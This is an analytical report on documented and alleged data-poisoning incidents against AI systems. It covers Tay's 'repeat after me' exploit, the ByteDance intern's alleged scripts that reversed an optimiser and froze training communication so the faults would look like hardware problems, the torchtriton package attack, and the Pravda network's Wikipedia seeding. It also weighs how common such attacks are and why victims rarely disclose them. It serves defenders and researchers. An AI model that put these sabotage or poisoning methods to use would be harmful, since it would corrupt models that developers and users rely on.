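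Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog by an outside analyst, reconstructed the day's events from posts on Twitter and 4chan. The first 4chan discussion of Tay began at 11:00. Users provoked the bot more or less at random for almost six hours, and the analyst concluded that these provocations had not poisoned it. At about 16:50 one user found the "repeat after me" command, and five minutes later another posted instructions on 4chan.

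The analyst originally called this poisoning, assuming that Tay added the repeated text to its vocabulary and used it in later conversations. The analyst then searched for examples of such reuse, found none, and withdrew the claim. The blog is still an outsider's reconstruction, and its author acknowledged having no access to Tay's code.

Tay posted some offensive tweets without being given the command. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Verge took replies like this as a sign that Tay was learning from some of the abuse. The analyst thought Tay had clumsily assembled the sentence from a large body of existing text. Microsoft had built Tay from public data, so the parts of the sentence could have been in that data before anyone on 4chan had heard of Tay.

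To investigate whether users had poisoned Tay's training data, Microsoft could have put the same questions to the original chatbot and to the version it took offline. It never published such a comparison or the technical details of the vulnerability. The attack on Tay is confirmed, but the evidence of poisoning therefore remains weak.

The same blog quotes an anonymous developer whose own small chatbot began making racist remarks a day or two after launch. The developer used the logs to trace its hostility towards Asians to one particularly abusive user. Months later, after many other conversations, the bot still occasionally made such remarks. Nobody has verified the story, but it contains better evidence of learning than the Tay case, because the developer could connect particular inputs with behaviour that persisted.

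### The ByteDance intern

In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu for interfering with his colleagues' training runs. Chinese news outlets call the incident *toudu*, or "poisoning", although ByteDance accused him of changing code.

ByteDance sued Tian, a former intern, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and demanded a public apology. He allegedly tampered with code in June and July 2024, significantly disrupting a research project. According to Wang and Jin, in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, an internal memo of 5 November 2024 said that Tian was dissatisfied with how the company allocated resources.

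A Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2024) described an alleged attack on the infrastructure ByteDance used to train large language models. According to online rumours, the attack involved 8,000 processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims greatly exaggerated and said the incident affected only one research project in its commercial technology team.

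The case returned to the news in October 2026, after Tian had raised nearly $30 million for a new AI company. 杨 (2026) reported in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that a court had treated his conduct as a breach of contract and ordered him to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan. ByteDance appealed, and the second court had not yet ruled.

In a podcast interview, Tian admitted that he had asked GPT to write a program that stopped or froze another intern's jobs. He said he used it about five times over ten days because this intern kept stopping other people's jobs and the managers did nothing. He denied that this was poisoning.

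On the day of the podcast, former colleagues released a long technical report that contradicted Tian. According to *双面田柯宇* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), they said the sabotage began in March 2024 and continued until someone caught him in the act on 30 July. They also said his personal directory contained attack scripts. One reversed the optimiser, the part of the training code that adjusts a model's parameters, and another made communication between processors freeze at random with a very low probability. Faults like these would look like unreliable hardware.

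These are one side's allegations in an unresolved dispute, and Tian had not publicly answered them when the article appeared. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet Phoenix (凤凰网), found that all three people who signed a similar document had worked at ByteDance as interns or staff, and that two were lead authors on one of the projects Tian allegedly sabotaged. This makes the document more credible but does not prove its claims about him.

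If the allegations are true, somebody sabotaged the training of several models through the code rather than the data. An insider who can edit the training code does not need to plant false examples.

Data poisoning can't be ruled out. The first project that the colleagues say Tian disrupted used captions that another model had already converted into lists of numbers, and the team kept these on a server that the whole group shared. Changing those numbers would have been data poisoning, but the scripts listed above interfered with the training program.

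### Deleted data and stolen files

Another Chinese case did involve training data and ended in a prison sentence. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a report from Hong Kong, describes an engineer named Wang at a technology company in Beijing. His department had moved its files to a new group of servers and told staff they would no longer be allowed to use the old ones. On 3 September 2024 Wang logged in to the old servers anyway and ran a command to delete everything in a folder belonging to the games department.

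The command ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff noticed. By then it had removed 89 terabytes, including training material the department had collected over several years and models it had developed itself. Training stopped while the company tried to recover the data.

Wang said he had thought nobody needed the files. Prosecutors found messages in which he agreed to let an acquaintance use the company's computing power, and concluded that he was making room for the acquaintance's model. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system, and he lost his appeal.

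Prosecutors presented this as Beijing's first criminal case about damage to an AI model. Wang deliberately destroyed training data but wasn't trying to change what a model learned. The company also found out sooner than it would have if he had poisoned the data, because work stops at once when a dataset is missing but can continue with a poisoned one.

The compromise of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, came through a software package and involved no training data. The toolkit's daily test version depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own site. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the main public site for Python code. The standard installer gave that site priority, so Linux users who installed the test version between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package.

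When a program loaded it, the package collected password files, access keys and up to 1,000 other files from the user's home directory and sent them to an outside server. People who had installed the stable version of PyTorch were not affected. The security company Wiz (2022) notes that the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

This was a supply-chain attack on people who build models, but the package only stole information. A similar attack could in principle have altered their datasets. PyTorch learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December and published a warning the next day, with the hash of the malicious file and a command users could run to check their machines.

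### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of Russia-linked websites that publish pro-Kremlin material in the style of news. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, presents it as a state-level attempt to poison AI systems.

The primer draws on investigations by Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. The investigators counted more than 180 fraudulent news sites and over 1,900 links to them in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. About four-fifths of the links were in the Russian (922) and Ukrainian (580) editions. Hershkovitz also describes edits to article text, such as calling the 2022 invasion of Ukraine an "internal conflict" and adding comments from invented experts.

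This is good evidence of a propaganda campaign, and some of the material may well have reached training datasets, since many include Wikipedia. The primer is inconsistent about how much more is known. Its summary says the content "may later be scraped" for training or turn up through retrieval, in which a chatbot searches for documents while answering a question. But the chapter on the case claims that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data".

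The evidence that content from the Pravda network entered chatbots' training data is that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot gave no warnings when people asked them about it. But a chatbot that finds a Pravda article through a web search can repeat it even if its training data contained nothing from the network.

Researchers can tell, to some extent, whether a chatbot got a false claim from web search or from its training data. They could ask the same question with search switched off and see whether the claim disappears. If it remains, they could try an older model whose training ended before the Pravda network published the claim. The newer model could still have learned the claim from another Russian outlet, so they would also need wording that appeared only on the Pravda sites, or access to the training data.

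Intent is also less clear than it looks. Propagandists have reason to edit Wikipedia because people read it, even if no AI company copies the article. The effect on a model could be the purpose of the campaign or a by-product.

### Artists and activists who poison openly

Some people openly try to poison AI models. Nightshade lets artists alter their pictures before posting them, so that an image generator trained on them without permission learns the wrong thing. Hershkovitz classifies its use as both protest and a way to protect intellectual property. Poison Fountain, the source of deliberately faulty text and code mentioned earlier, appeared in January 2026.

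The experiments described earlier suggest that both could work. Images treated with Nightshade made a generator produce images that didn't match its prompts, and most of Poison Fountain's code samples passed a public cleaning pipeline.

Neither result shows an effect on a company's released model. Artists can't check for such an effect, because companies that train image generators usually don't publish their final datasets or train a second model without the altered pictures to compare.

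Poison Fountain's errors also have no trigger, so correct examples of the same things counteract them. A campaign of random errors would probably need to supply a large part of the training data on a subject to have a noticeable effect. A rare subject, such as an obscure programming library, would be an easier target than Python in general.

These campaigns may have other effects, such as making AI companies spend more on filtering or persuading them to avoid certain websites. An activist might count that as success even if no model learned a false fact.

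### How demonstrations become incidents

Collections of attacks often list experiments alongside real incidents. The best-known is MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques and case studies run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATLAS grew out of an earlier project with Microsoft and others, which included *Case Studies Page*.

That early page describes 11 cases, each beginning with the words "Summary of Incident". Researchers or company red teams, which attack systems to test them, carried out eight of them. Only Tay, VirusTotal and a method for fooling face recognition involved anybody else. The page's rules for contributors encouraged this mixture because they called for attacks on commercial systems but allowed published research as well as real crimes.

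It is sensible for a catalogue for defenders to include both real attacks and exercises, because defenders want to know about a weakness before a criminal uses it. When MITRE (2024) added new cases, it said openly that they were based on "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises". Other people tend to drop the distinction when they describe the catalogue. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, an online glossary, calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals".

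Companies that submit cases to ATLAS have a reason to make them sound dramatic. The security company Trend Micro found 1,453 AI models in software registries exposed to the internet, and submitted a case that it called "a real-world data poisoning attack". Elsewhere it presents the same case as a scenario of how an attacker could poison a pipeline, which means that the poisoning was hypothetical, although the exposed registries were real.

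MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three grades for techniques. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Because the grades apply to techniques rather than individual cases, one disputed incident could be enough for a technique to be graded "realized".

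PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry on poisoned training data lists the 2023 web-scale study beside the VirusTotal case. The study did not poison anyone else's dataset. The word "incident" appears above the VirusTotal case, but it is easy to miss, and without it the two look like equivalent attacks.

The same confusion appears in Hershkovitz's primer, a document meant for governments. Its four "Prominent Real-World Data Poisoning Case Studies" are Tay, the Pravda network, the 2023 study of web-scale datasets and a 2018 experiment on doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The introduction to the list attributes the 2023 study to "technically sophisticated adversaries", who were in fact researchers at Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and other institutions.

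In the warfarin experiment, Jagielski and colleagues poisoned the training data of a model that predicts how much of the drug a patient needs. The recommended dose changed by an average of 93% for three-quarters of the patients. The patients were records in a research dataset, and nobody took a wrong dose. The chapter calls this a controlled research study, but the primer's summary leaves that out and lists the experiment with the other three cases.

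Two of the four real-world cases were experiments, and in the other two nobody has shown that planted data changed a model. The four cases are therefore not evidence that poisoning attacks have succeeded outside the laboratory. The primer's conclusion that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" is true in the sense that the attacks work in experiments and spammers have tried one on Gmail.

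The same document says that investigators have traced "several recent poisoning incidents" against public model repositories to contractors and companies close to governments. The footnote cites six works: two papers about experimental backdoors (one is the road-sign study by Gu and colleagues), three general overviews of attacks, and a law journal article on big data. Judging by their titles, none is a report on an incident.

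## Does the lack of reports mean that poisoning is rare?

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that poisoning is rare. If attacks were common and victims usually noticed and announced them, the public record would be much longer. But the record would look much as it does now if attacks were fairly common and victims seldom noticed them or usually kept quiet about them. Even an anonymous survey, which can reach victims who kept quiet, would miss attacks that the victims never noticed.

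### What 139 practitioners had seen

Grosse and colleagues asked their 139 respondents whether they had ever experienced a circumvention of an AI system, and 24 of them (17.3%) said yes. The researchers also asked for a short description and sorted the replies themselves:

| What the reply described | Replies | Share of all 139 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2 | 1.4% |
| Evasion, meaning inputs that fool a finished model | 3 | 2.2% |
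| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 | 4.3% |
| Another ordinary attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 | 2.9% |
| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 | 6.5% |

One of the two replies about poisoning describes the labellers mentioned earlier, who stalled or sabotaged work they feared would replace them. The other says only that someone had retrained systems "to provide false outputs".

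Two replies are too few for a precise estimate. If the 139 people were a random sample, the approximate 95% interval would run from 0.2% to 5%. A sample of this size would contain two or fewer such replies only about 3% of the time if the true rate were 5%, and two or more only about 3% of the time if it were 0.2%.

The real uncertainty is larger, because people chose whether to take part. Some declined because they knew too little about the subject, and their absence probably pushes the figure up. The figure may also be too low, because one person declined for confidentiality reasons and the academics in the sample had little chance to see an attack on a company. If all nine unclassifiable replies were also about poisoning, the rate would be 7.9%. The figure counts people who had ever seen an attack, so it isn't a yearly rate for organisations.

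Even a detailed reply can be hard to interpret. When the researchers later asked how relevant poisoning was, three people said they had encountered it. One described "something kind of like a poisoning attack" that turned out to be an accident. A badly configured filter had let too many samples of one malware family into the training data, and the new model performed worse than the old one. Another had seen poisoning only in a penetration test, in which hired testers attack a system.

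### A collection of 32 incidents

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with newly collected ones into a database of 32 incidents, which cover AI security in general, not just poisoning. Many of the incidents happened because someone ignored established security or privacy practices. The researchers also found that published accounts leave out so much about the company and its system that nobody can properly investigate the attackers' motives.

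The collection of reports supports the idea that attackers usually find an easier way in than the training data, but it can't show how often they do. Calculating a rate requires the number of organisations that were attacked and the number that could have been, and the collection includes only the cases that somebody noticed and was willing to describe.

### Surveys that report far higher rates

A much larger survey had a very different result. In 2025 IO, which sells a platform for managing security and privacy compliance, polled 3,001 cybersecurity and information security managers in the UK and the US. It reported that 26% of their organisations had suffered data poisoning in the past year. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* repeated the figure and said that people had previously thought such attacks more theoretical than widespread.

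With 3,001 respondents, chance alone would move the result by less than two percentage points either way. The problem is how a security manager would know. The freelance data scientists described earlier did not monitor their models for attacks, and most organisations in the Microsoft interviews said they lacked the tools to secure theirs. Suppose victims notice one attack in 20. For 26% of organisations to notice at least one in a year, each would have to suffer about six:

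> 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

Specialists with access to a model still can't reliably find a backdoor in it. These managers may have much better detection, and 86% of them said they felt prepared for data poisoning, but feeling prepared doesn't show that they can find a backdoor.

The 26% amounts to about 780 organisations that said they knew of an attack. If one in 20 of them had published an account, this sample would have produced 39 public cases in a single year, and if one in 100 had, about eight. The incidents examined earlier include no fully documented poisoning of a model, so either almost all of these organisations kept the attack private or many of them were describing something other than poisoning.

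The second explanation is more likely, because security companies and standards bodies define poisoning broadly. IO described it as hackers corrupting training data, which is close to the definition used here, but respondents may have had a broader one in mind. *Data poisoning*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, includes false documents in a retrieval system and hostile text in the tools an agent uses. It quotes a definition from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, which covers "attacks and failures" caused by an adversary or an "unsafe process". The badly configured malware filter would count as poisoning under that definition.

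If Grosse and colleagues had counted every yes in their survey as an attack on machine learning, they would have reported a rate of 17.3%. After they read the descriptions, the rate fell to 3.6%, and the rate for poisoning alone was 1.4%.

The IO survey's deepfake figure is another reason for caution about its poisoning figure. Only 20% of organisations reported attacks involving deepfakes (fake video or audio of real people), fewer than reported poisoning. Yet deepfakes are far easier to notice, since an employee who receives a fake call from the boss can later ask the boss about it.

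Many organisations don't know whether they have been hit by attacks that are more visible than poisoning. *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit* reports a poll by ISACA, an association of security and audit professionals, in which 35% couldn't say whether they had suffered an AI-powered cyberattack. These attacks use AI, for example for phishing, so the figure doesn't measure poisoning. But an organisation that can't recognise an attack on its staff or computers is unlikely to recognise one on its training data.

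Vectra AI checked several other major sources for an estimate of how common poisoning is and found none. These included the SANS 2026 AI Survey, Stanford's 2026 AI Index and published survey research from three market analysts. The word "poison" doesn't appear in the 64-page *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* from the World Economic Forum and Accenture.

### Would an attacker choose poisoning?

Poisoning may be rare because most attackers want money, access or information, and they can usually get these without touching a model's training data. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that a real attacker picks the easiest method that works. The gradients in the title are calculations that researchers use to design attacks on models.

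"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" describes a search of the AI Incident Database that found no attacks relying on gradient calculations. The researchers then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system was unsure about some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers closely examined a few of the others and found evasion tricks that had been known for decades. They admit that they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

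This is good evidence about evasion but weaker evidence about poisoning. An analyst can study a phishing page that fooled a detector, but a planted training example leaves no such page to study when the attack takes effect. Many poisoning attacks also need no calculation. The spammers who reported their own messages to Gmail as "not spam" used the kind of simple method that Apruzzese and colleagues expect from real attackers.

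In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) put the probability of a poisoning attack on an average company close to zero. They argue that someone with enough access to poison a company's data could usually do the same harm more directly. For example, an attacker who has broken into a hospital and wants to change a diagnosis can edit the patient's record instead of manipulating a model.

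To test their view, they reviewed the case studies in MITRE ATLAS and some well-known research attacks. Among the eight examples they collected, they found no poisoning by an attacker with limited knowledge of the victim's system. Their summary does list two examples under poisoning. One is a printed patch worn on a hat to confuse facial recognition, and the other is a misconfigured server that exposed a company's training data. Neither involved altered training data, so by the definition used here they found no poisoning at all.

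However, Raff and colleagues chose the near-zero probability by their own judgement rather than measuring it. They also excluded cases that relied only on human effort, such as Tay. That makes sense in a study of automated attacks, but it leaves out the simplest kind of poisoning, which may well be the most common. They also make an exception for companies whose models other companies build on, because a hacker could poison such a model and quietly influence every model built on it.

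Poisoning upstream data is also unreliable and can be slow, which makes it less attractive to a criminal. The attacker can't be sure that anyone will train on the planted data, that it will survive filtering or that the resulting model will end up somewhere useful. Stolen passwords can be used the same day, but a planted image has no effect until someone finishes collecting the dataset, which can take many months if it is large, and then trains and releases a model.

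This is why a low price doesn't necessarily make an attack attractive. Suppose a criminal could gain $50,000 by either of two methods. Phishing costs $500 and works 5% of the time, while poisoning costs $60 and works once in 1,000 attempts:

> phishing: 0.05 × $50,000 − $500 = $2,000
>
> poisoning: 0.001 × $50,000 − $60 = −$10

These figures are invented, and the result also depends on how much a successful attack is worth. The same poisoning attempt would be worth $4,940 on average to a government that valued a hidden backdoor at $5 million. Governments can also wait longer than most criminals. Spammers could benefit quickly from submitting false reports to a filter that keeps learning from user reports. The argument that poisoning is rare is therefore strongest for criminals who want quick money from a model trained on public data.

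Attacks on Hugging Face fit this reasoning. According to Vectra AI, the security company JFrog counted 495 malicious models there in 2025. In May 2026 another security company, HiddenLayer, described a model repository that had reached first place on the site's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. The attacker used this reach to install a program that stole browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The attacker could have distributed a subtly backdoored model instead, but the stolen passwords were useful immediately.

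MITRE ATLAS makes a similar distinction. On the scale described earlier, its July 2026 release rates publishing poisoned models as "realized" but publishing poisoned datasets only as "demonstrated".

Malicious code is much easier to find than malicious data, which weakens all this evidence. A scanner can recognise a program that steals passwords, and its victims may notice missing money. A backdoor planted through poisoned data is built to stay hidden, and when it takes effect, a victim may mistake the result for an ordinary error. If both kinds of attack were equally common on Hugging Face, security companies would still report far more malicious code.

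*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, says that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks on models. Their use of supply-chain compromise slightly weakens the case that poisoning is rare, because criminals could use the same skills to alter a dataset if they found a way to profit from it.

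### How much can public silence prove?

Suppose that 10,000 organisations train models, that 1% of them suffer a poisoning attack each year, that victims notice 5% of the attacks, and that they disclose 5% of those they notice:

> attacks per year = 10,000 × 1% = 100
>
> attacks noticed = 100 × 5% = 5
>
> attacks made public = 5 × 5% = 0.25

There would be a hundred attacks a year and one public case every four years. All four inputs are invented, so the result is not an estimate of how common poisoning is. The table shows how the result changes with different inputs. In the last column, the chance of seeing no public cases in five years is e^(−5 × cases per year), assuming that public cases occur independently.

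| Attack rate per year | Share noticed | Share of noticed attacks disclosed | Attacks per year | Public cases per year | Chance of no public case in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 100 | 0.25 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5% | 10 | 0.025 | 88% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 29% |
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 61% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 1,000 | 2.5 | Less than 0.001% |
| 1% | 50% | 50% | 100 | 25 | Practically zero |

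A hundred attacks a year can produce as many public cases as one attack a year, or even fewer, depending on how many victims notice and disclose them.

The lack of reports is still some evidence that poisoning is rare. If the detection and disclosure rates were both 5%, five years without a public case would be about three times as likely at an attack rate of 0.1% as at 1%. Someone who had considered those two attack rates equally likely should then favour the lower one by about three to one. Five years without a case would also practically rule out an attack rate of 10%. But these conclusions depend on knowing the detection and disclosure rates, and nobody has measured either for poisoning.

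The calculation also treats every attack as separate, but a single upstream attack can affect many organisations. Suppose the hundred affected organisations all trained on one poisoned dataset. If each had an independent 5% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one noticed would be over 99%. In practice they would probably run similar tests and miss the same backdoor, so the chance could be much closer to 5%. The attack could therefore stay hidden for years and then appear in a hundred organisations at once.

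A better way to estimate the rate would be to look for poison directly, without waiting for victims to report it. Suppose investigators examined 300 randomly chosen models with a method that finds half of all backdoors, and found none. If 2% of the models had backdoors, the chance of this result would be:

> (1 − 0.02 × 0.5)³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The investigators could then be fairly confident that the true share was below 2%, regardless of what the victims had noticed or disclosed. They would need a scanner with a known detection rate for the backdoors that real attackers use, but the scanners described earlier have been tested only on backdoors made by researchers. The search for split-view poisoning in image datasets was a small step in this direction. It found no sign of an attack, but it could not have detected images that were already poisoned when the curators collected them.

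## Why do organisations that find poisoning rarely disclose it?

An organisation that finds poisoned training data usually has no legal duty to disclose it and gains little by doing so. Many cases probably never reach a decision about disclosure, because nobody can show that the bad data was an attack. Direct evidence of these motives is scarce, since an organisation that keeps an attack quiet is unlikely to tell researchers why.

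Suppose a bank is a week away from releasing a new fraud filter. An analyst finds that 300 of the 600,000 training records are labelled "legitimate" but look like fraud. All 300 are payments to newly opened shops, and all the labels came from an outside company that reviews disputed payments for several banks. The table lists the reasons this case might never be published, the stage at which each would apply, and the evidence for each.

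| Why the case might stop | What supports this |
|---|---|
| The records look like ordinary mistakes | Real cases that outsiders could not classify, such as the VirusTotal uploads |
| Nobody can prove intent | Research on how hard it is to trace a model's behaviour to its cause |
| No team owns the problem | Interviews with practitioners, though about defence rather than disclosure |
| A full account would reveal data or the model | Mostly argument, though published accounts do leave out such details |
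| Publication could cost money or reputation | Mostly inference |
| No rule requires disclosure | The scope of the laws |

### From odd records to a suspected attack

Wrong labels alone would not alarm the bank. If reviewers normally mislabel one payment in 200, the dataset already contains about 3,000 mistakes, ten times as many as the analyst found. Only the pattern is suspicious. Suppose that one in 100 such clusters is deliberate, and that this pattern is 20 times as likely in an attack as in an accident:

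> odds of an attack = (1 ÷ 99) × 20 ≈ 0.2, or a probability of about 17%

These figures are invented, but they show how a competent analyst could record the cluster as a data-quality problem. The immediate repair is to delete or relabel the records, whether the cause was an error or an attack. With a release a week away, the bank has little reason to keep investigating the cause, and if nobody keeps a copy of the original records, the evidence is lost.

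To prove intent, the bank would need to know who assigned the labels and whether that person gained from them. The relevant logs may no longer exist. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that the EU AI Act requires organisations to keep certain system logs for at least six months, and that this period may end before anyone recognises a gradual compromise. Poisoned records can stay in a dataset for much longer than six months.

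Even when an organisation finds the records, a specific attack sample may not prove that the attack affected the model, as Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position: Mind the Gap*. They add that some poisoning, such as an attack that makes a model worse for only one subgroup, is especially hard to tell from an ordinary fault.

Somebody also has to pursue the case. The bank's data team may see a labelling problem, its security team may see no break-in, and the labelling company can blame careless reviewers. The interviews described earlier showed that people often assume another team is responsible for a model's security. Bieringer and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the cause makes it easier to pass the problem on.

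The EU has tried to prevent this at companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires these companies to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code also requires them to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. It doesn't cover a bank with its own fraud filter.

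### What would the bank lose by publishing?

A full account of the attack would let other people check it, but it would have to describe customers' payments and how the filter treats them. Fraudsters could use the details about the filter to design payments that get through it. The bank might also have promised confidentiality to its labelling supplier.

A shorter account would avoid most of these problems. Google described attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter, giving the method and rough dates without revealing any emails or the filter's design. So confidentiality better explains why published accounts contain so little detail than why an organisation would publish nothing.

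The bank might also worry that customers would lose confidence in it, that the supplier would sue, or that people whose payments the old filter had wrongly blocked would ask whether poisoning was the cause. These fears are plausible, but no study cited here measures how customers or courts respond to a disclosed poisoning attack.

There is better evidence that companies seldom report AI incidents of any kind. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared incidents from three public databases with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For 1,901 incidents, they could examine filings from both before and after the event. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and only 1% led a company to revise its risk warnings with a reference to the incident.

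The same companies often warned about such risks in general terms. Their filings covered the type of risk in 67% of cases involving system failures, a category that includes successful attacks. A company can therefore warn investors for years that someone might attack its AI without revealing whether anyone has. But the study covered only incidents that were already public, so it can't show how many attacks companies kept secret. Most of those incidents also had nothing to do with poisoning.

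Even without any fear of embarrassment, the bank has little to gain. Suppose that 50 other banks use the same labelling company, that a warning would save each of them $20,000 on average, and that preparing the warning would cost $100,000 in legal and staff time:

> benefit to the other banks = 50 × $20,000 = $1,000,000
>
> benefit to the reporting bank = −$100,000

The warning is worth ten times what it costs, but the bank that pays for it gets none of the benefit. These figures are again invented, but real reporting schemes have the same problem. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two public databases of AI incidents and finds that reporting to both is voluntary and neither offers an incentive. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a paper on India, lists missing incentives among the barriers to reporting,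 along with organisations' hesitancy and inconsistent rules.

### Would any law make the bank report?

A bank that finds poisoned records before releasing its filter probably doesn't have to report them if nobody broke into its systems. Most reporting laws apply to harm, serious disruption or stolen data, and none of these has occurred.

| Law | What it makes organisations report | Would the bank have to report? |
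|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | No |
| NIS2, on the security of essential services | Significant security incidents | No, though a similar law for banks might apply after a break-in |
| GDPR, on personal data | Breaches of personal data that put people at risk | Probably not |
| US securities rules | Matters that a reasonable investor would consider important | Almost certainly not |
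| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents at developers of the largest AI models | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents at developers of the largest AI models | No |

The AI Act rules the case out in two ways. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI* lists the four kinds of result that make an incident serious:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
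- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The 300 records had none of these results. Fraud filters also generally fall outside the high-risk category. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, a system whose main purpose is to detect fraud isn't high-risk, even if it otherwise would be.

The answer could change if the poisoned data had been in a credit-scoring model, which is normally classed as high-risk, and the released model then discriminated unlawfully against some applicants. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for the most serious disruption of infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that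 could affect a later investigation, so it couldn't quietly retrain the model.

Sources disagree on when this duty starts. *Beyond Predictable Paths* gives 2 August 2026, the date in the original law. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU passed in 2026, postpones the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Council of the EU, 2026). Latvia's central bank applies the later dates to incident reporting as well, in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. This reading makes more sense, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed.

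Even when the duty to report applies, the public may learn nothing because, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, reports go to market surveillance authorities. The law also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, whether or not somebody attacked the system.

The authorities may also have trouble with poisoning because a poisoned dataset could cause minor harm through many separate products, none of it serious enough to report. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, raise a similar problem with AI systems that interact. They criticise the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that one system causes one incident.

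The answers for the other laws depend more on the details. EU banks normally report security incidents under DORA, a financial-sector law, instead of NIS2. A break-in at the bank to change the labels might be reportable even though the poison did no harm, but there was no break-in if a reviewer at the labelling company entered false labels through an ordinary account.

Under the GDPR, changing the labels on real customers' payments could count as an unlawful alteration of personal data. But an organisation doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and here the bank corrected the labels before using the filter.

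Under US securities rules, 300 bad records would matter to investors only if they were a sign of a much larger problem. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the SEC has declined to adopt rules specific to AI. The California and New York laws apply to developers of the largest models, and a fraud filter is far smaller than those models.

### Why the system for software flaws doesn't fit

Software engineers have shared information about security flaws since 1999 through a catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). A typical record identifies a product, the affected versions and the flaw. The person who finds the flaw usually tells the maker first and delays publication for an agreed time so that the maker can prepare a fix. The compromised PyTorch package described earlier suited this process because users could easily check whether they had it.

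Bieringer and colleagues argue that the same approach is "doomed to fail" for AI security. The 2025 version of their paper gives seven differences:

1. **Confidentiality:** Researchers can usually inspect flawed software, but companies often keep their models and training data secret.
2. **General weaknesses:** A software flaw belongs to a particular program. Almost every model is vulnerable to some known kind of attack, so reporting that a model can be poisoned tells nobody anything new.
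3. **Frequency:** Attackers can make endless variations of a malicious example, and a scheme that requires lengthy work on each could be overwhelmed.
4. **Missing fixes:** A software maker can often repair a flaw before the agreed publication date. The maker of a model may have no reliable fix.
5. **Unclear causes:** The source of a fault could be the data, reused model parameters or code, and an investigator may be unable to prove which.
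6. **Different uses:** A model that confuses red and green is dangerous in a car but much less so at a supermarket checkout.
7. **Overlap with ordinary attacks:** A thief can copy a model's file or imitate the model by sending it many questions. Practitioners often treat both as the same loss, although they require different defences.

The bank's case illustrates the first, second and fifth differences. The bank doesn't want to share its payment data, everyone knows that false labels can damage a fraud filter, and nobody can tell whether someone falsified these labels deliberately. A record stating that "fraud filters are vulnerable to label flipping" would be useless, because other banks would want to know that someone may be flipping labels now, through a particular supplier.

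Bieringer and colleagues therefore want reports to show which weaknesses attackers actually exploit. A company that can't share its model could identify the cause of an incident and reproduce it on a public model with independent data. For example, the bank could plant similar false labels in a public set of payments and measure the effect on a simple filter. They admit that this works only if the company has found the real cause. They also discuss using cryptography to prove facts about a model without revealing the model, but consider the technique immature.

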